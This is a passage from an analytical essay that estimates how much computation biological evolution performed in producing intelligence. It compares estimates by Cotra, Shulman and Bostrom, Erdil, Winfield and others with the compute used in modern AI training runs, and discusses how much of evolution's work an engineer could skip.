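### The cost of simulating them

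The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how closely the program imitates it. Some models treat whole groups of neurons as a unit and require very little computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, and multicompartmental models add more detail by dividing each neuron into many parts.

Shulman and Bostrom want the run to finish in a year, so the computer has to simulate a billion years of neural activity a billion times faster than it happened. The required computing rate is therefore 10^25 neurons, times 10^9 for the speed-up, times the rate needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The table below shows the results for their inputs. The last column is the total computation for the year, which is each rate times the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7.

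| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

The highest rate matches the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's published range, 10^44 FLOP/s. The lowest rate differs from their lower end of 10^31, which looks like an arithmetic error, because their inputs give 10^34. A rate of 10^31 would allow each neuron a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes, and even their least demanding model requires a thousand times as much.

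Correcting the slip helps their case. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that pace would raise 10^16 to about 10^31. By their published figure, that would be nearly enough for the least demanding version of the simulation, although they say it would not close the gap. By the corrected figure, the computer would still be a thousand times too slow.

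The one-year deadline affects the rate but not the total, so totals are better for comparisons with other estimates and with the training of modern AI systems.

Almost all of the spread in the table comes from disagreement about how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. Estimates differ by ten orders of magnitude, depending on how much of the neuron's behaviour the simulation has to reproduce, so a tenfold error in the number of insects would matter little. The same uncertainty affects every estimate of this kind. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in their 2023 review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, that published figures for a single human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

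### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate of evolution's computation comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Cotra tried to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could measure this directly, so she used six quantities based on biology, which she called anchors, as guesses.

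One anchor is the activity of a human brain from birth to the age of about 32, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Three others assume that researchers scale up ordinary neural networks until they run on about as much computation as a brain, with medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. The evolution anchor covers the activity of every animal nervous system since the first neurons and is larger than any of these.

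Cotra calculated it from three numbers:

- Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, which is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. She rounded this to 10^16.
- Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. She took 10^21.
- Each nematode's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The well-studied species *C. elegans* has some 7,500 connections between neurons, so this allows a little over one operation per connection per second.

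The worms together perform 10^25 FLOP every second, and over 10^16 seconds that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra let worms stand in for the whole animal kingdom because animals with tiny nervous systems seem to do about as much computing in total as those with the largest brains. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. But the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas the worms have probably been numerous throughout.

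Shulman and Bostrom's least demanding simulation would take 3 × 10^41 FLOP, very close to Cotra's total, even though they counted mainly insects. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both estimates assume little computation per neuron. Cotra allowed about 33 FLOP/s for each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*. If she had used the 1,000 FLOP/s of Shulman and Bostrom's very simple neuron model, her total would have been 3 × 10^42 FLOP, and with a Hodgkin–Huxley model it would have been over 10^45.

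Some later accounts get the anchor wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives it as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

Cotra herself doubted that transformative AI would need 10^41 FLOP, and she gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast. The anchor is the right guess only if human designs save very little computation compared with simulating selection from an extremely primitive start, such as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells.

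Other people relied more heavily on the evolutionary anchor, treating it as an upper limit on the computation needed. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere found it plausible that anyone who spent as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a human. Even sceptics would then have a reason to expect AI once computers can supply that much. But the anchor's figure of 10^41 is an upper limit only if evolution used no more than that, and Sempere thought the figure might be far too low.

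### The cost of the world

Sempere objects that nobody can simulate a brain without simulating what it senses. A program that plays the board game Go needs a record of the board as well as a network to choose the moves. Similarly, a simulated worm needs soil to crawl through and bacteria to eat, but Cotra's total includes only its neurons.

Sempere suggested two simulated worlds for comparison. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that runs at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A weather-forecasting supercomputer, which simulates only the atmosphere, runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Both figures are rates, so they have to be multiplied by a length of time before they can be added to Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed the Minecraft hardware would run for 10^16 seconds, which gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP. They did the same with an older, slower atmospheric computer and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP. The weather supercomputer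 Sempere chose would reach 6 × 10^32 FLOP in the same time.

All of these totals are negligible compared with 10^41. If one copy of such a world were enough for all the animals, Sempere's objection would make no practical difference.

One copy is unlikely to be enough. Earth has about 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, so 10^21 worms work out at two million per square metre. If an engineer gave the world as much computation as the worms' neurons, each square metre would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, to simulate everything the worms touch, eat and push aside. Giving every worm a world that takes as much computation as Minecraft would raise the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. That is surely too much, since Minecraft's hardware mostly draws pictures for a human player. The right amount for a worm's world might be 10^3 FLOP/s, which is negligible, or 10^9 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times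 the computation for its neurons.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the simplest world that could produce intelligence and gave up after about fifteen hours. They couldn't decide how detailed the world should be, how much of the planet to include or which quiet periods of history to leave out. They also noticed that the more they guessed at what would have been enough for evolution, the less their answer reflected what evolution actually used, which the anchor was supposed to be based on.

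In her review of Cotra's forecast, Jennifer Lin argued that simulated animals would need bodies, because a brain influences its survival only through senses and limbs. She also thought that evolution had searched a much larger range of brain designs than researchers explore, including designs whose wiring changes during an animal's life. She expected both to increase the computation required but didn't say by how much.

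The largest estimate, by a blogger writing as Meandering Moose, assumes a simulation of every atom. It starts from 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by 10^6 to include other living things and their surroundings, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think 1 FLOP is probably far too low, because atoms affect one another and the work grows faster than the number of atoms. They also found no justification for the factor of 10^6. Nobody has shown that evolving a mind requires tracking every atom, so the figure is best read as an illustration of how much computation total fidelity would take.

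An engineer could avoid simulating physics by giving each candidate a robot body and letting it live in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom thought the costs of this would be prohibitive, even if someone could build robots that survived and reproduced in the wild. The robots would also have to evolve in real time. A computer may be able to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, but robots the size of animals might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

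### Estimates from energy

An estimate based on energy avoids some of these choices. Computation uses energy, and scientists know fairly accurately how much energy Earth receives. In notes on Cotra's anchor, Ege Erdil used that figure to estimate an upper limit on the computation evolution could have performed, in neurons or anything else.

His calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt report it, begins with the 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth takes in from the Sun each year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of empty space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so Earth's yearly energy could pay for roughly 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made several deductions:

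| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more than the minimum energy | 4 to 5 |
| Most of Earth's energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

Erdil's deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, but his deductions are equally consistent with any billion-year total from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

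Ahuja and Schmidt thought they could lower this figure. Very little of the sunlight reaching Earth powers information processing, so the average joule of it probably supports less computation than a joule of food does in a human being. Using the efficiency of the human body instead of Landauer's principle, they calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's estimate. Using the brain alone gave 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses were lower still, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

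The change in efficiency doesn't account for most of the reduction. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets about 10^13 FLOP from each joule of food. At that rate, the energy that Earth receives in a billion years would support 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Reducing this to 2 × 10^40 requires a further cut by a factor of about two million, which must come from other assumptions in Ahuja and Schmidt's spreadsheet. A large cut is reasonable, since hardly any sunlight ends up powering a nervous system, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of that cut. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work in about ten hours a week over two months and published it as an unpolished draft, so 2 × 10^40 deserves less confidence than the word "bound" suggests.

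Energy limits also apply only to what nature did. Simulating a process can take much more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. Evolution may well have performed fewer than 10^45 operations in nervous systems, even if an engineer would need many more to copy the whole process.

### Winfield's estimates

Winfield estimated an upper limit, in joules, on the energy evolution used by adding up the energy that living things have captured by photosynthesis. They have captured about 3,000 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10^18 joules) a year since plants spread over the land 390 million years ago, and half that during the three billion years before. The total is 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. People used 539 exajoules in 2010, so matching the total at that rate would take about ten billion years.

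For a lower limit, he counted only our own ancestors. He divided their history into seven stages, from single cells to hominids, and for each stage multiplied the energy an individual uses before reproducing by the population size and the number of generations. The population sizes were little more than guesses, such as 10,000 for early mammals and 1,000 for hominids. He reported a total of about 8,000 exajoules, but he made another mistake, and the result for every stage is ten times too high. The inputs in his table give about 790 exajoules, which is only about as much energy as humanity uses in a year and a half.

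The two limits differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and the true figure depends on how much of the rest of life was necessary for people to evolve. Winfield's lower limit leaves out insects and land plants, although our ancestors ate both and many plants need insects to pollinate them. He thought nobody could ever tell which species mattered, since each one shaped the conditions in which others evolved.

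The same choice affects the estimates in FLOP. If 1,000 hominids were alive at a time for six million years, each with a brain that performed 10^15 FLOP/s, their brains performed about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra's figure is 500 million times larger. An engineer who already had a simulated ape and a world for it to live in would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for the last stage alone.

Winfield also estimated the energy that artificial evolution would need. In his example, a population of 100 simulated robots, with about 100 artificial neurons each, evolves for 1,000 generations on one desktop computer. This takes ten hours and 9 million joules, or 90 joules for each robot tested. Because a human brain has far more connections, he expected a creature of similar complexity to need 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy, and probably more, since complex creatures take longer to test.

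*What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Robohub, 2014) estimates that simulating and testing one human-equivalent creature would take 0.1 exajoules. It multiplies this by a million to account for the population, the generations, other species and failed runs. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of the world's energy use.

Both numbers are uncertain. Multiplying 90 joules by 10^12 gives less than a thousandth of 0.1 exajoules, so he must have allowed generously for longer tests. Computers have also become more efficient since 2014. But a million tests is very few for evolving a human mind when his simple robots needed 100,000, and he himself called the figure very optimistic. The estimate still shows that energy could be a serious obstacle even for someone who skips most of natural history.

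### Comparison with present computers

The largest training run whose size is publicly known is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second of animal life, that equals 50 seconds of evolution.

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or one the size of Grok 4's. At that rate, the site would need about 17 trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

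Growth in computing power shrinks such gaps faster than one might expect. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The last column of this table shows how many years it would take, at that rate, to get from the computation used to train Grok 4 to each estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total (FLOP) | Years at fivefold growth |
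|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | Earth's energy, using the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10^40 | 19 |
| Cotra | Animal nervous systems | 10^41 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected | Neurons simulated in groups | 3 × 10^41 | 21 |
| Erdil | Earth's energy, using Landauer's principle | 10^45 | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | Neurons simulated in great detail | 3 × 10^51 | 35 |
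| Meandering Moose | Every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 48 |

At fourfold growth, Cotra's figure would take 24 years to reach, and at sixfold growth, 18. By this calculation, computers would match evolution's neurons in the 2040s and simulate every atom of the living world in the 2070s. The second date is implausible, which is a reason to doubt the first.

The growth rate depends on things that can't increase fivefold a year for long, such as the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that the leading developers should reach around 2027. They could compensate by adding chips faster, but that would be expensive. One of the largest data centres in Epoch AI's records, at New Carlisle in Indiana, cost about $35 billion.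 A site a hundred times as powerful would cost $3.5 trillion at the same price per chip and would still leave a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

Energy is a harder limit. The New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the site performs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would use as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 40,000 years.

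Better chips would help a great deal, but Landauer's principle limits them too. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If a FLOP takes at least 100 erasures, as Erdil assumed, then 10^41 FLOP would use 30,000 exajoules even on a machine operating at this limit, which is more than fifty years of the world's energy use in 2010. The only ways around this are to use fewer erasures per operation or to compute without erasing information, which is possible in theory. So the pessimists are right that neither a larger budget nor another few decades of ordinary progress in chips would make a literal rerun of evolution feasible.

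The totals also don't account for timing. Parents have to live before their offspring do, so extra machines allow a larger population but can't make generations follow one another any faster. In Shulman and Bostrom's one-year run, everything happens a billion times faster than in life. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so a simulated person would have to react in a quarter of a billionth of a second, during which light travels 7.5 centimetres. The machine simulating that one brain would have to be small enough for signals to cross it in that time and perform 10^24 FLOP/s, over a thousand times the output of the whole New Carlisle site. The run could slow down once large brains appeared, but it would then take much longer than a year.

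All these comparisons assume that an engineer has to repeat everything evolution did, and most people who expect artificial evolution to work believe that much of it was unnecessary. Modern AI systems offer some support for the idea that intelligence can be produced with less computation. Ahuja and Schmidt found it hard to take the anchor seriously when GPT-4 could do so much after a training run equivalent to two seconds of worm activity. But GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved, so its training run is weak evidence of how much computation is needed when starting from a few dozen nerve cells.

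### What became of the forecast

Cotra combined her six anchors with predictions about spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and estimated that transformative AI would most likely arrive in the 2050s. By 2022 she had revised her estimate to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that most forecasters who expect present methods to succeed now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Her largest mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. A 2025 review by John Crox compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements and found that she had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing. But she expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more useful each year, and they made it about three times as useful each year. Together with growth in computing power, this increased developers' effective resources 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she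 predicted. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on one study of programs that classify images, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

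The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a human-sized network that plans over hours or days. The forecast's failure is therefore not evidence that evolving intelligence would take less than 10^41 FLOP. Nobody has tested that figure, because no evolutionary run has used even a trillionth of that compute.

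The faster progress in algorithms also doesn't justify an earlier date for matching evolution. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's figure would close in 14 years instead of 20. But the improvements Epoch AI measured reduce the compute needed to train neural networks by gradient descent. They don't reduce the number of worms in a rerun of evolution, and there is no reason to expect them to cut the compute needed to simulate soil or water to a third every year.

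## How much of evolution's work an engineer could skip

An engineer trying to reproduce evolution's results would leave out whatever had nothing to do with intelligence and try to do the rest more efficiently, so the totals in FLOP are only a starting point. Cotra estimates that all the animal nervous systems that have ever existed performed a total of 10^41 FLOP. Cutting that by a factor of a thousand would hardly help, but a factor of a trillion might make the project affordable fairly soon.

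### The proposed savings

Shulman and Bostrom listed several ways an engineer could do better than nature. Some of them do not reduce Cotra's estimate, because she never counted the work they would save.

Cell chemistry is the clearest example of work an engineer can skip, since every evolutionary program already runs without it. But skipping it doesn't lower Cotra's count, which begins with the first neurons and so already leaves out the billions of years of chemistry before them.

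An engineer can also select for intelligence directly. Natural selection favors traits that help organisms leave descendants, and much of it acted on traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites. By a standard approximation, the time a mutation takes to spread is inversely proportional to the advantage it gives. Raising the advantage of a cleverer brain from 0.1% to 10% would cut that time a hundredfold, and later improvements that depend on the first could start sooner. Programs can select for one chosen trait, as OneMax shows. Selecting for general intelligence would require a test that can tell a slightly cleverer worm from a slightly duller one, and the argument assumes that such a test is possible.

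The same difficulty affects graded tests. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a person watching would notice when a population gets stuck at a local optimum and would step in, either by encouraging more exploration or by setting a smooth series of problems that lead up to the hard one. They cite the AI researcher Shane Legg, who discussed scoring candidates on pure intelligence tests arranged this way. The idea is reasonable, but the tests would have to range from the level of worms to the level of people, and a gap anywhere in the series would stop the run.

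Nature also keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their bearers, while a program can keep a record of these and stop trying them. This saves less than it might seem to, because an embryo that dies before it grows a nervous system adds nothing to a total that counts only neurons. An engineer could probably save more by using similarities between mutations, which natural selection does not do. If one kind of change usually helps, the engineer can make more changes of that kind. Evolution strategies already do something like this when they combine the scores of all the random nudges, including the bad ones, into one update.

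Shorter tests could save a lot of computation, since most of it goes to scoring candidates. Shulman and Bostrom think a program could judge a candidate without simulating its brain for a whole lifetime. Replacing 32 years of life with a one-hour test would cut the computation needed to score a human-scale brain by a factor of almost 300,000. The same test would cut it by a factor of only about 500 for a worm that lives three weeks, and Cotra's total is made up of worms. Short tests have been shown to work for fixed skills, such as finding an exit. They work least well for measuring how much a candidate can learn over a long childhood, which matters most to someone trying to evolve general intelligence.

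The last proposal is to replace the natural world with an abstract one, such as a game or a set of mathematical problems. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that AI programs already developed in such worlds, but these programs were narrow, and a sceptic can reply that general intelligence needs surroundings more like those of our ancestors. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP already leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world, so using a simpler world would keep the requirement from rising above that figure but wouldn't lower it.

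### Five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total savings, which they wrote "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The table reduces Cotra's estimate by each of these amounts. The last column shows how long the remaining computation could run a single human-scale brain at 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Orders of magnitude saved | FLOP still needed | Compared with Grok 4's training run | One human-scale brain could run for |
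|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^41 | 200 trillion times as much | 3 × 10^18 years |
| 5 | 10^36 | 2 billion times as much | 30 trillion years |
| 10 | 10^31 | 20,000 times as much | 300 million years |
| 25 | 10^16 | a fifty-billionth as much | 10 seconds |

The bottom row can't be right. It allows only enough compute to run one human-level mind for ten seconds, and just testing an evolved mind would take longer than that. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude makes more sense when applied to Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which assumes very detailed neurons. That would leave 3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used. But much of the reduction would come from using a simpler model of the neuron, and Cotra's estimate already assumes a simple one.

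If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach 10^36 FLOP about 13 years after Grok 4 and 10^31 after about six. The difference between skipping five and ten orders of magnitude matters a great deal, especially because growth at that rate can't last long.

Even with a saving of ten orders of magnitude, an engineer would not have enough computing power. The brains of Winfield's 1,000 hominids alone come to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, twenty times the 10^31 that would be left. Further savings would have to come from the hominid stage, where the brains are largest and the abilities take longest to test.

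### How little selection writes in a generation

An engineer could also look for work to skip by asking how much information selection puts into the genome. Kimura's 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* treated selection as a process that builds up the instructions for making an organism. This information is naturally measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

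In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) considered two parents with 16 children. If the population is to stay the same size, only two of those children, on average, can reproduce. Going from 16 to two means halving the number three times, so selection supplies at most three bits of information. He estimated roughly one bit per generation for mammals, for the whole species rather than for each animal.

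In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defended a similar limit that he had first derived in 1995. If each couple has N offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation in the long run, counting only information that shows in the phenotype. For example, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if it evolves to have only blue-eyed members.

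The usual rate of evolution would be well below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The whole organ is too unlikely to appear at once, so it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and their share takes some 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

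The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. As Worden describes the model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits, as in OneMax. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, but with sex it can gain on the order of √G bits.

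The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. With 10,000 bits set at random, the average fitness is 5,000 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good bits. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genes, and their children again differ by about as much as before, so selection can repeat the gain in the next generation. Without sex, good mutations in two families can never be combined in one descendant, and one family has to replace the other. For a genome of 10^8 bits, roughly Worden's figure for ours, the standard deviation is 5,000 and the gain is about 4,000 good bits per generation.

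Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness simply adds up absurd. The letters of a gene don't contribute independently to how a protein folds, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme does. He argues that fitness is closer to a product than to a sum. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because which candidates survive in MacKay's model depends only on how they rank, and multiplying factors ranks them in the same order as adding the factors' logarithms. A product of many small advantages therefore behaves like MacKay's sum. The objection does hold for parts that are worthless unless all of them are present, because one missing part makes the whole product zero.

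In MacKay's model, sex doesn't have to speed up the spread of a new trait, because thousands of bits improve at once, each of them slowly. Worden also says he can think of no mechanism by which sex could speed up that spread, but his example follows one trait at a time. Hledik (2022) proved a general bound on the information gained per generation and found that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each place in the genome, which resembles MacKay's model more than Worden's example. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Worden's limit doesn't seem to agree with a computer simulation either, and his paper may be wrong. Since the effects of real genes sometimes add up and sometimes depend on one another, the rate in nature probably lies between the two results.

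Worden estimates that animals have had about 100 million generations since brains appeared. If each generation added a tenth of a bit to the brain's design, the design of any animal's brain would contain at most about 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte. Dividing Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP by this gives 10^34 FLOP per bit, which is 20 million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

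An engineer should be able to do better than that. Suppose each candidate is a human-scale brain that runs for a simulated year, which takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If each test provided one useful bit, ten million tests would supply the whole design, using 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If the program recorded a thousand results for each candidate and could use them all, the total would fall to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4's training run. Gradient descent gets still more from each test by computing a correction for every parameter. These figures are best cases, because they assume that every result provides new information about how to change the design, whereas a low score usually shows only that something is wrong.

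At MacKay's rate, however, selection could turn nearly all of a 10^8-bit genome from random to good in about 20,000 generations, a tiny part of the time available. Something other than the speed at which selection writes information into the genome would then have limited evolution. Useful variations may have been slow to arise, or the environment may not have rewarded them, and richer scoring would do little about either. A big saving from a better learning signal therefore depends on something like Worden's limit being right.

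Worden also concludes that a human brain is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains, because human brains have grown rapidly for only about two million years, which he thinks is too short for much new design. (His figure of 10,000 generations implies 200 years per generation. At 25 years each, there would be 80,000, still less than a thousandth of the total.) If he is right, someone who had evolved the equivalent of a chimpanzee could get much of the way to the equivalent of a human by making its brain bigger. This conclusion also depends on the disputed limit.

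### Yudkowsky's case against evolution as a designer

Yudkowsky argued that evolution is such a poor designer that we can infer little from the work it needed about how much an engineer would need. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he used two textbook formulas. If carriers of a mutation have 1 + s times as many children as others in a population of N, the mutation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread to everyone. With an advantage of 3%, that is 768 generations in a population of 100,000. Most such mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare, and the chance of spreading is only about 2s, or 6%. If one dies out, it may take a hundred generations for the same copying error to happen again in a population of a million. On these figures, a 3% improvement that needs only one copying error takes about 1,700 generations to get established in the larger population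 and another 900 to spread.

Evolution takes even longer to produce designs with several interdependent parts. Suppose mutation B gives an advantage of 5%, but only to animals that already have mutation A. While A is present in 1% of the population, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third part that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B is common. The resulting design also stays within the species, so foxes get no benefit from a better snake venom. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and then post the code for others to copy.

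A computer program can avoid some of these delays by copying an improved candidate into every place in the next generation, so that the improvement spreads in one step instead of 768. But it first has to identify the improvement. If scores vary by chance as much as the number of surviving offspring does, the program needs about 9,000 lives of each type to be reasonably sure of a 3% difference. Part of nature's slowness therefore comes from the noise that hides small advantages, and an engineer can avoid it only by finding a more reliable score. Spreading one candidate everywhere also destroys the variety that later generations would have recombined.

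One reader replied to Yudkowsky that 768 rounds of testing for a 3% improvement might be worthwhile if each round required few enough resources. But Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that genetic algorithms could design programs of about 37 lines and were hopeless at anything larger.

Yudkowsky later applied this reasoning to forecasts in a 2021 essay on biological anchors, which Ahuja and Schmidt's review summarises as advice to discard the anchors completely. His main point was that different methods use computation in different ways, so the amount one method used doesn't show how much another will need. He wrote that years earlier he had dismissed an estimate based on evolution's computation as absurdly large. Marius Hobbhahn drew a milder conclusion from the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms and would cut the weight of Cotra's evolution anchor from 10% to 3%.

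Cotra's report already contained a reply to this kind of criticism. Once people can afford the compute for a demanding route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or one that needs less compute, so the demanding route's requirement is still a rough upper limit. This reply holds if the demanding route would succeed with the stated amount of compute. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2008 that evolving AI would work eventually, but the 10^41 FLOP estimate covers only neurons, and nobody knows whether a run that included nothing else would produce intelligence.

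Yudkowsky's case is strongest as a reason to expect engineers to succeed by a method other than selection, so it supports the argument from problem difficulty. It is a much weaker reason to expect success from running selection on a computer. If random change without foresight designs things as badly as he says, a program that uses it will have many of the same weaknesses, however fast the computer.

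### Work that only looks wasteful

Some of the work listed as avoidable may have been necessary. Baum roughly estimated how many creatures have ever lived to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Even 10^40 trials, the top of his range, are only enough to try every string of 133 bits, and real genomes are enormously longer. Evolution must therefore have had a landscape on which good designs lie close to other good designs, and an encoding in which random changes fairly often produce a working animal.

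Baum considered the organisation of the genome part of this structure. Eyes show how old components can help later evolution. They evolved separately in many kinds of animal, but Shulman and Bostrom note that they all use proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had.

An engineer who skips the microbial era has to supply a substitute for that organisation, and a bad one could make the search much longer. If one mutation in a thousand were useful in nature's encoding and one in a billion in the engineer's, the search would need a million times as many trials, which would cancel a millionfold reduction in computation. Nobody has measured either number for brains, so the example shows only how much could depend on the encoding.

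Lin points out that evolution searched a wider range of brain designs than researchers do, so an engineer has to choose how much of that range to search. Fixing the layout of a neural network and evolving only its weights makes the search much smaller, but the search will fail if no network with that layout can be generally intelligent. Allowing any layout removes this risk but makes the search larger. Language models repeat a few simple kinds of layer many times, and their success is some evidence that a narrow range of designs can contain a good deal of intelligence. But people chose those layouts after years of experiment, so an engineer who borrows them is relying on human insight as well as selection.

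According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin doesn't expect the simulated environment to be a technical obstacle, given what virtual reality can already do, although it could take a significant share of the computation. But Ahuja and Schmidt point out that a total based on neurons leaves out how interactions with other animals shaped intelligence. An animal benefits from being a little cleverer than its rivals, whatever their level, so competition gets harder as the population improves, without anyone having to design harder tests. Toffoli's trees grew taller for the same reason. Worden favours a similar explanation for language, in which people used it to display their intelligence for up to two million years, under sexual and social selection. If he is right, an engineer who replaced the rivals with a fixed set of puzzles would remove the pressure that produced language.

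Rivals of the same species would add little computation, because the program has to simulate every candidate anyway and each can serve as part of the test for the others. Other species would add more, because their brains must be simulated too and none of them is a candidate. Winfield's energy estimates for our own ancestors and for all of life differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude, so leaving out the other species might by itself achieve the middle figure in Shulman and Bostrom's range of reductions. But leaving them out would also remove the predators, prey and competitors that our ancestors had to outwit, and there is no evidence yet that intelligence would have evolved without them.

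## Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth was luck

An engineer who copied everything evolution did, including the rivals and predators, could still fail if evolution produced intelligence on Earth only by luck. Both formal arguments from evolution assume that human-level intelligence was not very hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth is only weak evidence for this assumption.

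### Why our existence is weak evidence

An observation selection effect exists when some property of a thing is correlated with someone being there to observe it. *Observer selection effects* gives the example of two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. A person who joins each equally often spends two-thirds of their waiting time in the slow one, so at a typical moment of waiting they are in the slow queue, although half the queues are fast.

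The effect is much stronger for evolution. Every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, whether most planets with life produce a civilisation or, in the extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 does.

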